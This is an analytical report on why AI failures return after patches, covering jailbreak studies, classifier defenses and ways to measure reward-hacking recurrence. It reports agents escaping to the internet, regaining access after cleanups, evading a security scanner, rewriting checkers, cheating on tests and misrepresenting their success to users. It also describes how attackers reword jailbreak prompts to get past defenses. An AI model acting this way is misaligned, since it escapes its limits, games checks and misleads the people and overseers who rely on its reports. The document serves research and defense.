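On four occasions, OpenAI made a fix and then continued running agents: after the long-running model's failures, on July 5, in August, and before the October restart. An escape followed two of these fixes. The models, environments and monitoring all changed between fixes, so the four are not random trials of the same kind of fix. Even if they were, the 95% interval for how often an escape follows a fix would run from 7% to 93%.

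The number of known incidents also depends on how hard the companies look for them, and the delays before discovery varied widely. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By late October, OpenAI's review had led it to notify more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

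| Incident | Began | Found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three incidents reported in July | April | July | About three months |
| OpenAI, first unintended internet access | May 26 | July 19, although one team saw instances in late May | 54 days |
| OpenAI, research model online during training | September 20 | Same day | 15 minutes |

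The failures began at different times between January and September, but they look like a sudden wave because their disclosures clustered between July and September. The incidents that became public are also only part of the total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

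One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible. The record shows that agents can regain access within days of a cleanup, and that they can keep looking for a better cheat after finding one that works. It can't show that OpenAI's fixes drove the agents to new routes, because OpenAI reports no comparison run without the fixes.

The Straits Times and Bloomberg reports mention no new escape after October 1, but GPT-6.2 was released less than seven weeks after the restart. An escape that went unnoticed for as long as Anthropic's January incident would not be discovered until spring 2027.

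## Jailbreak patches: recurrence driven by attackers

In the 2026 incidents, the agents found their own way back to the internet, but with chatbots, outside people usually look for ways around the safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give an answer its safeguards should withhold, such as help with making a weapon.

A blocked jailbreak that returns in new wording counts as displacement if judged by the result. But the model may be unchanged, and it gains nothing from giving the forbidden answer. Attackers search for the new wording, and they often succeed. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers publicly broke many published defenses within hours of their release.

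### A year of jailbreak prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts revised and shared jailbreak prompts over more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 in 250 days.

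Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar text. Most groups had fewer than nine prompts and lasted an average of 42 days, while the larger ones lasted an average of 208 days and spread across more sites. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary the prompts that work and drop the rest, roughly as an evolutionary algorithm would.

To see what OpenAI's patches did, the team tested three versions of GPT-3.5 on 390 questions that the company's policies ruled out. They asked each question alone and with each of 55 jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest groups. The table shows how often the model answered.

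| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The November version had some new defense against these prompts. The defense seems to have reacted to the text of the prompts rather than the questions, because the model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with a blocked prompt. When the researchers reworded the prompts automatically, the average success rate rose to between 27% and 39%, and the most effective prompt's rate rose to between 52% and 86%. It typically took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original success rate. The model's weights did not change during these tests, so this was a narrow patch that missed slight variations of the same exploit.

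Jailbreak prompts also grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated models. Attackers may have been responding to each patch with more elaborate prompts, but longer prompts were not reliably more successful, and a new model might lead people to write longer prompts whether or not it blocks any jailbreaks.

### Blocking a family of prompts

Peng and colleagues tested whether a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing it once. They gave the defense one successful example of each of six known types. A language model then wrote 1,000 similar prompts per type, which the team used to train a classifier, a smaller model that screens each message before the main model answers it.

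The success rate fell more than 240-fold for new prompts of the same types and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the defense had not seen. Without the generated examples, the classifier let through 12% of attacks on average, compared with 1.3% with them. Another defense, which filtered messages for particular patterns of text, did well against the original types, but its performance dropped much more than the classifier's on the altered versions.

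After a 15-fold reduction, an attack that used to work once in 3 attempts works once in 45, if the attempts are independent. Real attackers would learn from each failure and look for a way past the new classifier, but the test did not capture this because the researchers chose their altered versions in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who understand the method might design around it. A developer also has to notice the first successful attack, so the approach is better suited to harms that take many exchanges than to harms that a single answer could cause.

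### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both users' questions and the model's answers. They learn from artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered people up to $15,000 to attack a prototype and find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the attacks in the 113 reports submitted got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

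The test was demanding, but the prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs.

Participants also exploited the contest's automatic grader, which compared each answer with a list of expected details. The best reports mostly exploited the grader rather than the classifiers, for example with very long answers that collected points through length. The participants were paid according to a proxy score and gamed it, as coding agents game test suites.

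Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty program found one universal jailbreak against the original system. *Constitutional classifiers*, an unofficial repost of a company announcement, dates that discovery to a public demonstration in February 2025, in which the system held for five days against 339 active participants.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic found two weaknesses in the earlier design and replaced it three times, paying people to attack each version. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities," which are attacks that got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

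| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which judges questions and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that judges each answer together with its question | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0 |
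| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activations | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rate fell by almost three quarters between the first row and the last, but the counts are small. If the production version were no better than the earlier design, attackers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. The evidence that the newer designs as a group beat the old one is stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them. The questions and payments also changed partway through.

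Queries also vary in how much effort they take. Participants sent the production version about 114 queries per hour, so software may have produced many of them. If attackers send more careless queries, the success rate per query falls even if the defense is no better.

The zeros in the last column depend on who was attacking. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the program did, with automated tools and substantial effort.

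### Expert hours as a measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures attack effort by timing its own experts. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, but finding them now takes longer. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

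The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the experts had to develop the 7-hour attack themselves, so part of the 40-fold difference may reflect how much attackers already knew about each system. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend.

The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that experts needed 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times also varied by provider, from about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models to about 5 hours for others. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability, as measured by a science benchmark, and its resistance to attack. It attributes the gains mainly to the effort companies put into defenses.

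### Separating the attackers' search from the model's

When a blocked failure returns in a new form, a developer can check whether it also occurs without an attacker by sending the patched system a fixed set of ordinary requests written before the patch. A jailbreak should disappear in this test, but a learned exploit should still appear. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, records cheating by agents that nobody asked to cheat.

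The "question alone" column in Shen and colleagues' results is a simple version of this test. The rate in that column stayed at about 41% while the success rate of jailbreak prompts fell sharply, so the November defense had weakened the jailbreaks without changing how often the model answered the plain questions. After the patch, the average jailbreak prompt worked less often than asking the question directly. Much of the 41% came from milder topics, such as legal advice and political campaigning, while the March version answered only 5% of the questions about illegal activity. The UK AI Security Institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Those are gaps in coverage, and a developer who discovers one after a patch should not count it as a returned jailbreak.

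Test requests may not resemble real use, so a developer should also look for the failure among ordinary users. Failures that depend on attackers should be concentrated in a few accounts that repeatedly trigger the safeguards. If the failure rate hardly changes when those accounts are excluded, attackers are probably not the main cause. Zhang's study of coding sessions suggests that failures can occur without attackers, since some agents misrepresented their success to users who were simply trying to get work done. The check is imperfect because skilled attackers can spread attempts over many accounts, and an innocent user can copy a jailbreak prompt from a website.

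Another comparison separates the effect of attacker effort from that of training. A new release usually changes both, because the model comes with new training and attracts new attackers. A developer can freeze the model and give attackers more hours, then replay a fixed set of attacks on checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different points in training. If successes rise only with attack hours, the attackers are doing the searching. If the same attacks succeed more often at later checkpoints, training has made the model more vulnerable to them. That would not show that training was searching for the forbidden answer, because training for helpfulness might weaken refusals as a side effect.

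A developer can also try the new prompt on models the attackers never touched. If it works there, the failure could have returned without the patched model adapting. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, most of them written for ChatGPT, on several models. The most effective prompts succeeded between 91% and 97% of the time on four models from other developers, but those models also answered many of the questions without a jailbreak. On average, the prompts raised the answer rate by 28 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 18 on Vicuna, but only 8 on ChatGLM, 3 on Google's PaLM 2 and 1 on Dolly, which answered 86% of the questions anyway. Counting only the most effective prompts would make the attacks seem to carry over much better than they typically did.

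Carrying over to other companies' models is weaker evidence than the other tests, because those models can also share habits from training. In *Coding or Cheating?*, for example, agents from different developers searched for leaked answers with similar commands. Trying the new prompt on the same model from just before the patch is more informative. If it works there as well, the weakness was already present, and the patch only gave people a reason to look for it.

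### When both are searching

Attackers increasingly use models to search for jailbreaks. Some of Sharma and colleagues' participants used other language models to develop their attacks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attacking software may learn from its failures, and its developers may have trained it for this purpose, but the model under attack does not change. Under the tests above, these jailbreaks would count as attacker-driven, provided that the developer counts computing time as effort. Counting only expert hours would be misleading, because an attack could take a person very little time and a computer a great deal.

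In other cases, an agent works around a refusal or a block to finish an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's long-running model did this when it got past a security scanner that nobody had told it to evade. The institute has reported similar behavior in its own tests. In July 2026 it described cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These failures would return even without hostile users, so banning accounts or blocking prompts would not stop them.

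The two kinds of search can also combine, with a hostile user providing the goal and a persistent agent finding a way around the block. An investigator who sees only the transcript might blame either one. To tell them apart, the investigator could give the same agent a harmless goal and the same block, and give the hostile goal to a less persistent model. If the agent gets around the block for the harmless goal too, the developer has a problem that better screening of users' requests would not solve.

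### What a higher price buys

The institute broke every system it tested, so jailbreak defenses have not worked if the standard is that a failure never returns. Some have worked well at increasing the effort an attack takes. Raising the time required from 10 minutes to 7 hours puts an attack out of reach for many casual users, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

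A successful jailbreak can also make a model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues used a set of difficult science questions to test two attacks that had gotten past the earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without either attack, but only 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that people could find attacks that reduce the model's ability less.

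Partial success also matters less when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues modeled an attacker as good as their best participant, who could get a detailed answer for any given step 60% of the time. For a project that needed detailed answers at ten steps, the attacker would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that partial answers are useless, and neither assumption is strictly true.

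Finding a jailbreak may take 30 hours, but copying one takes minutes. One of the most effective prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection had been online for more than 240 days. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore protects a system only until somebody publishes the attack. After that, protection depends on how quickly the developer blocks it. Bounties don't directly measure this difficulty, because they reflect what a company is willing to pay. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system, compared with $15,000 for the prototype.

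Attackers can also switch to another system. If one developer's safeguards take five hours to break and another's take 30 minutes, a patch by the first may send people to the second. This is displacement too, although the patch would look successful in the first system's own record. Models with openly available weights are the easiest alternative. Davies estimates that they are about 15 times easier to break than closed systems, and their developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

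The UK AI Security Institute calls the time that strong safeguards can provide an "adaptation buffer," when governments and companies can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. According to its report, open models are four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, even a closed model that nobody could jailbreak would delay access to a new capability by less than a year, unless developers of open models find a way to keep the capability out of their models.

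## How to measure recurrence

Expert hours are a sensible measure when outside attackers search for new forms of a failure. When training or the model does the searching, a developer needs to know how often the failure occurs, how soon it returns after a patch, and how many ways of producing it remain.

### Rates before and after the patch

A developer can measure the exploit rate, the share of rollouts that gain the unearned result, at three times. Call it h₀ before the patch, h₁ just after it, and h₂ after further training. To get h₁, the developer freezes the policy and runs it in the patched environment, so that it has not yet learned anything from the change. The share of the old rate that has returned is then

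(h₂ − h₁) ÷ (h₀ − h₁).

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent cheats in 40% of rollouts before the patch, 2% just after it and 26% after another week of training. The patch cut the cheating rate by 38 percentage points and 24 of them came back, so 24/38, or 63%, of the reduction has been lost. If this fraction is 0, cheating is as common as it was just after the patch. If it is above 1, cheating is more common than before the patch.

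Splitting each rate shows how the cheating returned.

| | Before the patch | Just after | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patched exploit | 38% | 0% | 4% |
| All other exploits | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Total | 40% | 2% | 26% |

Of the 24 percentage points that came back, 4 are rediscovery and 20 are displacement. Other exploits rose from 2% of rollouts before the patch to 22% after it, and only that growth counts as displacement. A team that started its log on the day of the patch would mistake all 22 points for new behavior.

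The ratio can mislead unless the three rates are reported with it. If a patch cuts cheating from 40% to 30% and the rate stays there, the share regained is zero, although the patch barely worked. If a patch cuts cheating from 5% to 4% and the rate returns to 5%, the share regained is 100%, but with 500 rollouts at each point, a one-point change could easily be due to chance.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on the denominator. Khalifa and colleagues left out solutions that failed the visible tests, because a model that failed every test would otherwise look honest. After a patch, this kind of rate can rise even when cheating falls. Suppose 1,000 rollouts contain 400 successful exploits and 300 honest passes, so exploits make up 57% of passes. A bad patch then blocks 380 of the exploits but also rejects 290 of the honest solutions. Exploits now make up 67% of passes, even though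 there are 95% fewer of them. Dividing by all rollouts avoids this problem, as long as the developer also reports the honest pass rate. Exploit attempts that earn no reward need a separate count, since a patch may stop an exploit from earning reward without stopping the model from trying it.

### Time until the next exploit

Rollouts are the best unit for measuring the time to the first new exploit, because one training step can contain a few hundred rollouts or 25,000. Many exploits appear once and vanish, so it also helps to record both when an exploit first appears and when it takes hold, for example when it appears in more than 5% of rollouts for ten steps in a row.

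Some runs end before any new exploit takes hold. Excluding them would understate how long patches last, and counting them as permanent successes would overstate it. Medical researchers use survival curves to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. The usual method, Kaplan-Meier estimation, updates the curve each time a failure occurs, using only the runs still under observation at that point.

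Suppose a team patches ten runs and plans to train each for 300 more steps. New exploits take hold in four runs, at steps 50, 80, 120 and 200. One run crashes at step 100 with no new exploit, and the other five finish without one.

| Step | Runs still under observation | Share that survive this step | Chance that a patch has held so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 80 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
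| 120 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 200 | 6 | 5/6 | 57% |

The crashed run counts as a success up to step 100 and then drops out. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* notes that earlier researchers used this method to study how quickly people found and fixed bugs in the Linux and BSD kernels.

A survival curve shows when exploits first appear but not how common they become. Khalifa and colleagues trained small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, then applied reinforcement learning. With Llama-3.2-3B, cheating reached roughly 80% at every setting, and more examples of cheating only made it start sooner. With Qwen2.5-3B, cheating leveled off at about 19% in the 5% setting, well below the others. A patch could likewise delay an exploit or reduce its eventual rate without doing the other.

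The same curves work for a frozen model. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The researchers hid the answer in a file the models could find. The models often played several games before opening it, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

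Ten games by one model are not ten independent observations. If the model first cheats in game four and continues to the end, it has discovered the cheat once and repeated it six times. Roth and colleagues count a whole series as cheating if any game in it was, which avoids this problem but makes the rate depend on the length of the series. A model with an independent 5% chance of cheating in each game would cheat in 5% of one-game series and about 40% of ten-game series. Rates before and after a patch are comparable only if the series are equally long.

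### How many exploits remain

A developer can also plot the number of distinct exploits found against the number of cheating rollouts examined. If the curve flattens, the search is running out of exploits that this policy can easily find. If it climbs steadily, more remain, unless the search procedure requires novel exploits, as Dynalize's and SocioHack's did.

A rule, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next cheating rollout will show a new type of exploit. It divides the number of exploit types seen exactly once by the number of cheating rollouts examined. If 200 cheating rollouts include six types that appear only once, about 3% of further cheating rollouts should show a type nobody has seen.

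Capture-recapture estimates the total number of types. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here two independent training runs take the place of the two catches. Suppose one finds 12 types of exploit, the other finds 10, and 6 types appear in both. The second run found 6 of the first run's 12 types, so it seems to find about half of what exists. It found 10, so about 20 exist:

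N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20.

Together, the runs found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 types, which leaves about 4 unseen. This estimate is rough because the counts are small. A standard 95% interval for the total number of types extends from the 16 already found to about 25.

The formula assumes that all exploits are equally easy to find, and they seldom are. Suppose there are 48 types: 8 easy ones that each have an 85% chance of turning up in a run, and 40 hard ones that each have a 10% chance. Each run would find about 11 types, and about 6 would appear in both. The formula would give an estimate of only about 19 types, because most of the overlap comes from the easy ones. About 33 of the 48 would still be unseen after both runs.

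Real data show the same error. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try 49 repository bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, writing patches meant to pass each task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan called a task hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Three runs with identical instructions found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. Together they found 35, of which 29 turned up in at least two runs.

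These totals imply that 21 tasks appeared in all three runs, 8 in two and 6 in only one. On average, a pair of runs had about 24 tasks in common, so the two-run formula gives an estimate of 34, fewer than the 35 that the three runs found. If the tasks had been equally easy to hack, we would expect about 18 in all three runs, 13 in two and 3 in one. A mixture of easy and hard tasks should produce this pattern, with more tasks appearing in all three runs and more in only one.

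Some of the differing patches may have been valid alternative fixes. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report described, the runs found 12, 11 and 9 tasks. The count also depended on the attacker. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, found only 11 tasks by the broader count.

The two runs must also be independent. Runs that start from the same model tend to find the same exploits, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Runs with different training histories can overlap too little, which raises it. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated another model's solutions nearly always cheated by rewriting the checker, while a 3-billion-parameter model that went straight into reinforcement learning always changed the target number. Their exploits barely overlap, so the formula would give a very large estimate or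 divide by zero.

The sampling method also changes the count. When the 7-billion-parameter model always chose its most likely output, it never cheated by changing the puzzle. With ordinary random sampling, it occasionally did, in under 0.1% of its cheats. A developer who tested only the most likely outputs would have missed that exploit.

### What software security shows about repeated discovery

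Security researchers use "rediscovery" slightly differently, to mean two people independently finding the same flaw, whether or not anyone has patched it. Their results help show how unevenly search is spread over faults, which capture-recapture depends on.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private collection of exploits for flaws that the software's makers did not know about. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports in public databases, mainly for web browsers and Android. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) used more than 31,000 browser reports and separated those on stable versions, which ordinary people use, from those on development versions.

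| Study | Software | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Ozment (2005) | Microsoft products | Just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection of exploits | 5.7% a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable and development | 8.6% and 4.3% |
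| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable and development | 9.3% and 12.4% |

Much of the spread comes from how each study counted. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of Black Hat conference slides, warns that the RAND percentage varies greatly with the time interval. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that the study counted only discoveries that became public, not those that governments or criminals kept secret (The Intercept, 2017).

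The measured rate depends just as much on what counts as a duplicate. The first version of *Taking Stock*, announced in July 2017 (Schneier, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, 2017), put the rate of vulnerability rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%. The team then found that Chrome's database also marked reports as duplicates when Google's automated testing software generated them or when one person reported a flaw twice. After the team checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about 3 percentage points.

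Differences in search effort can also affect recurrence rates. Stable versions of Chromium had about twice the rediscovery rate of development versions, but they also had 1,297 outside reporters compared with 198, and their flaws stayed open for an average of 81 days compared with 12. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable versions are harder to find than those in development versions.

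They also found that second reports cluster in the first days after the original and then continue at a low rate for a long time. They attribute this to a limited pool of flaws that are easy to find and others that may stay hidden for years. Rediscovery rates also differed by type of flaw. If exploits in training environments vary as much in how easy they are to find, capture-recapture will give only a minimum estimate of their number.

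AI tools have made the searchers less independent. In *Significant raise of reports*, Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026) wrote that two people now found the same bug with AI tools every day, which had never happened before. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports that Linux creator Linus Torvalds attributed the duplication to people using the same tools. Two audits of a training environment by the same model could agree closely for this reason and still miss most of its loopholes.

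Deciding whether two findings describe the same flaw takes a lot of work, even when researchers know what they are looking for. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) asked three models to find six known bugs. An attempt counted only if the model identified the right location, root cause, trigger and plausible impact. People had to judge each attempt because keyword matching could not reliably distinguish the target from other bugs in the same file. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none.

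### Checking the detector and the patch

All these measures depend on recognizing exploits, including ones nobody anticipated. The developer therefore needs a detector that is not used in the patch or the reward.

*Countdown-Code*, the puzzle environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, can detect hacks in different forms because its true reward is exact. The model receives a point if its own copy of the test passes. A separate program, whose result never enters training, checks the model's expression against the original numbers and target. A rollout counts as a hack if it passes the first check but fails the second. This catches any exploit that leaves the puzzle unsolved, but it would miss a model that copied a correct answer from somewhere, as coding agents copy published fixes.

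Most tasks have no such formula. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to judge their ordinary programming problems, and its agreement with human labels was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also caution that cheating in the puzzle is open and happens in one step, so the puzzle is weak evidence about exploits that a model hides or spreads over a long task.

Roth and colleagues planted the loopholes themselves, as Efroni did in his command-line tasks. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games and put four kinds of exploit in it. Across 12 models, the average cheating rate was 34.8% for bugs in the game's rules, 17.5% for reading an opponent's private instructions, 12.7% for files containing the solution and 3.8% for altering what an opponent sees. A model's rate on one kind did not predict its rate on another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's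 instructions in 60% of series but altered what the opponent saw in only 5.7%.

In such an environment, an experimenter could close one loophole, know exactly which others remain, and compare a capture-recapture estimate with the true total. Roth and colleagues tested frozen models and did not close any loopholes, but they suggest using the environments in training as future work. As in Efroni's tasks, the program that records cheating detects only the planted exploits, and its records don't show whether a model opened a file to cheat or out of something closer to curiosity.

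The developer must also confirm that the patch closed the loophole, because otherwise an exploit that never went away will look like a rediscovery. Rajan's audit, first released in June 2026, shows how easily this check can go wrong. One language model wrote new tests to block the exploits that the audit had found, and another judged whether each test would work. Based on those judgments, the June version reported that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired.

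Rajan later ran every test on both the correct fix and the exploit. A working test has to accept the fix and reject the exploit. The judge had given 92 "blocks" verdicts, and the runs could settle 61 of them. Thirty of those 61 were wrong, because 14 tests rejected the correct fix and 16 let the exploit through. In the cleanest comparison, the judge rated seven hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

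When Rajan added a step that ran each new test on the correct fix, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected it. Training with such tests would withhold reward from honest work, which tends to make exploits more attractive. The audit also had errors. In some runs, a file had changed unnoticed, and 19 of the 20 exploits that the new tests targeted were not the ones Rajan had verified.

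### An experiment with controls

A good experiment would start with about ten separate training runs that have each learned an exploit. The researchers would copy the policy from each run into four arms and give each arm the same number of further rollouts. The rates in the last column are invented and continue the earlier example.

| Arm | What the researchers do | Other exploits at the end |
|---|---|---|
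| No patch | Continue training as before | 5% |
| Sham patch | Stop, make a harmless edit that leaves the loophole open, and restart | 6% |
| Frozen policy | Close the loophole and stop updating the model | 2% |
| Real patch | Close the loophole and continue training | 22% |

A team with only the real patch would see other exploits rise from 2% to 22% and might attribute all 20 points to the patch. The sham arm shows that 4 of those points would have appeared anyway, which leaves 16 for closing the loophole. The sham patch is needed because restarting a run or editing its files can change a policy's behavior even if the edit doesn't close a loophole. The frozen arm shows that the rise depended on further training, and that the policy was not just switching to an exploit it was already prepared to use.

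Neither SocioHack nor Ward and colleagues' test of penalties included all four arms.

Each starting run counts as one observation, however many rollouts it contains. If new exploits took hold in 7 of 10 patched runs and 2 of 10 sham runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Detecting a small effect would take many more runs.

Researchers should settle on a detector before they start and keep its results out of the reward, because a policy penalized for triggering a detector can learn to evade it. People should also label a random sample of rollouts from every arm, including rollouts the detector did not flag, without knowing which arm each came from. Before training, researchers should write down which of the four sameness criteria they will use and what counts as a failure taking hold. They should also write down how long they will train, because a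 team that keeps training until something new appears will usually find it.

### How much one recurrence shows

When a failure returns after a patch and nobody has run the controls, the strength of the evidence for continued optimization over separate faults depends on how likely the return was under each explanation. For example, a new exploit with the same reward might appear within a month 60% of the time if optimization is still pushing toward it, and 10% of the time if the system has separate faults. The return would then be six times as likely under continued optimization. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of continued optimization would now be about 86%.

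The 10% figure matters as much as the 60%, and it rises quickly in a badly built environment.

| Chance of a return from separate faults | How many times likelier under optimization | Belief in optimization, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 92% |
| 10% | 6 | 86% |
| 20% | 3 | 75% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% |

Measured base rates vary widely. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in security research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. After engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro, Rajan's attacker still found a way to pass without a correct fix on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. The first figure counts incomplete fixes and the second counts tasks with a loophole, so neither is exactly the rate this calculation needs. But if the chance of a return under optimization is 60%, a 7% base rate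 would make a return about nine times as likely under that explanation, and a 23% base rate would make it less than three times as likely.

A month without recurrence after a patch is also evidence against continued optimization. If the chance of recurrence within a month is 60% under continued optimization and 10% otherwise, a month without recurrence is less than half as likely under continued optimization (40% versus 90%), so a 50% belief in it should fall to 31%.

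Repeated returns add less evidence than they seem to. If two returns were independent, their combined factor would be 36. But suppose the 10% rate for separate faults is an average over many environments, of which 80% are well built and have a 2.5% rate, while 20% have many loopholes and a 40% rate. Two returns from separate faults then happen about 3.3% of the time, mostly in the environments with many loopholes, and the factor is only 11. Auditing the environment for other loopholes would show which kind of environment it is.

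The developer also has to count every patch, including those that nobody wrote about. If each patch has a 10% chance of being followed by the same kind of failure from a separate fault, a team that ships 20 patches has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure come back, even without any optimization pressure toward it.
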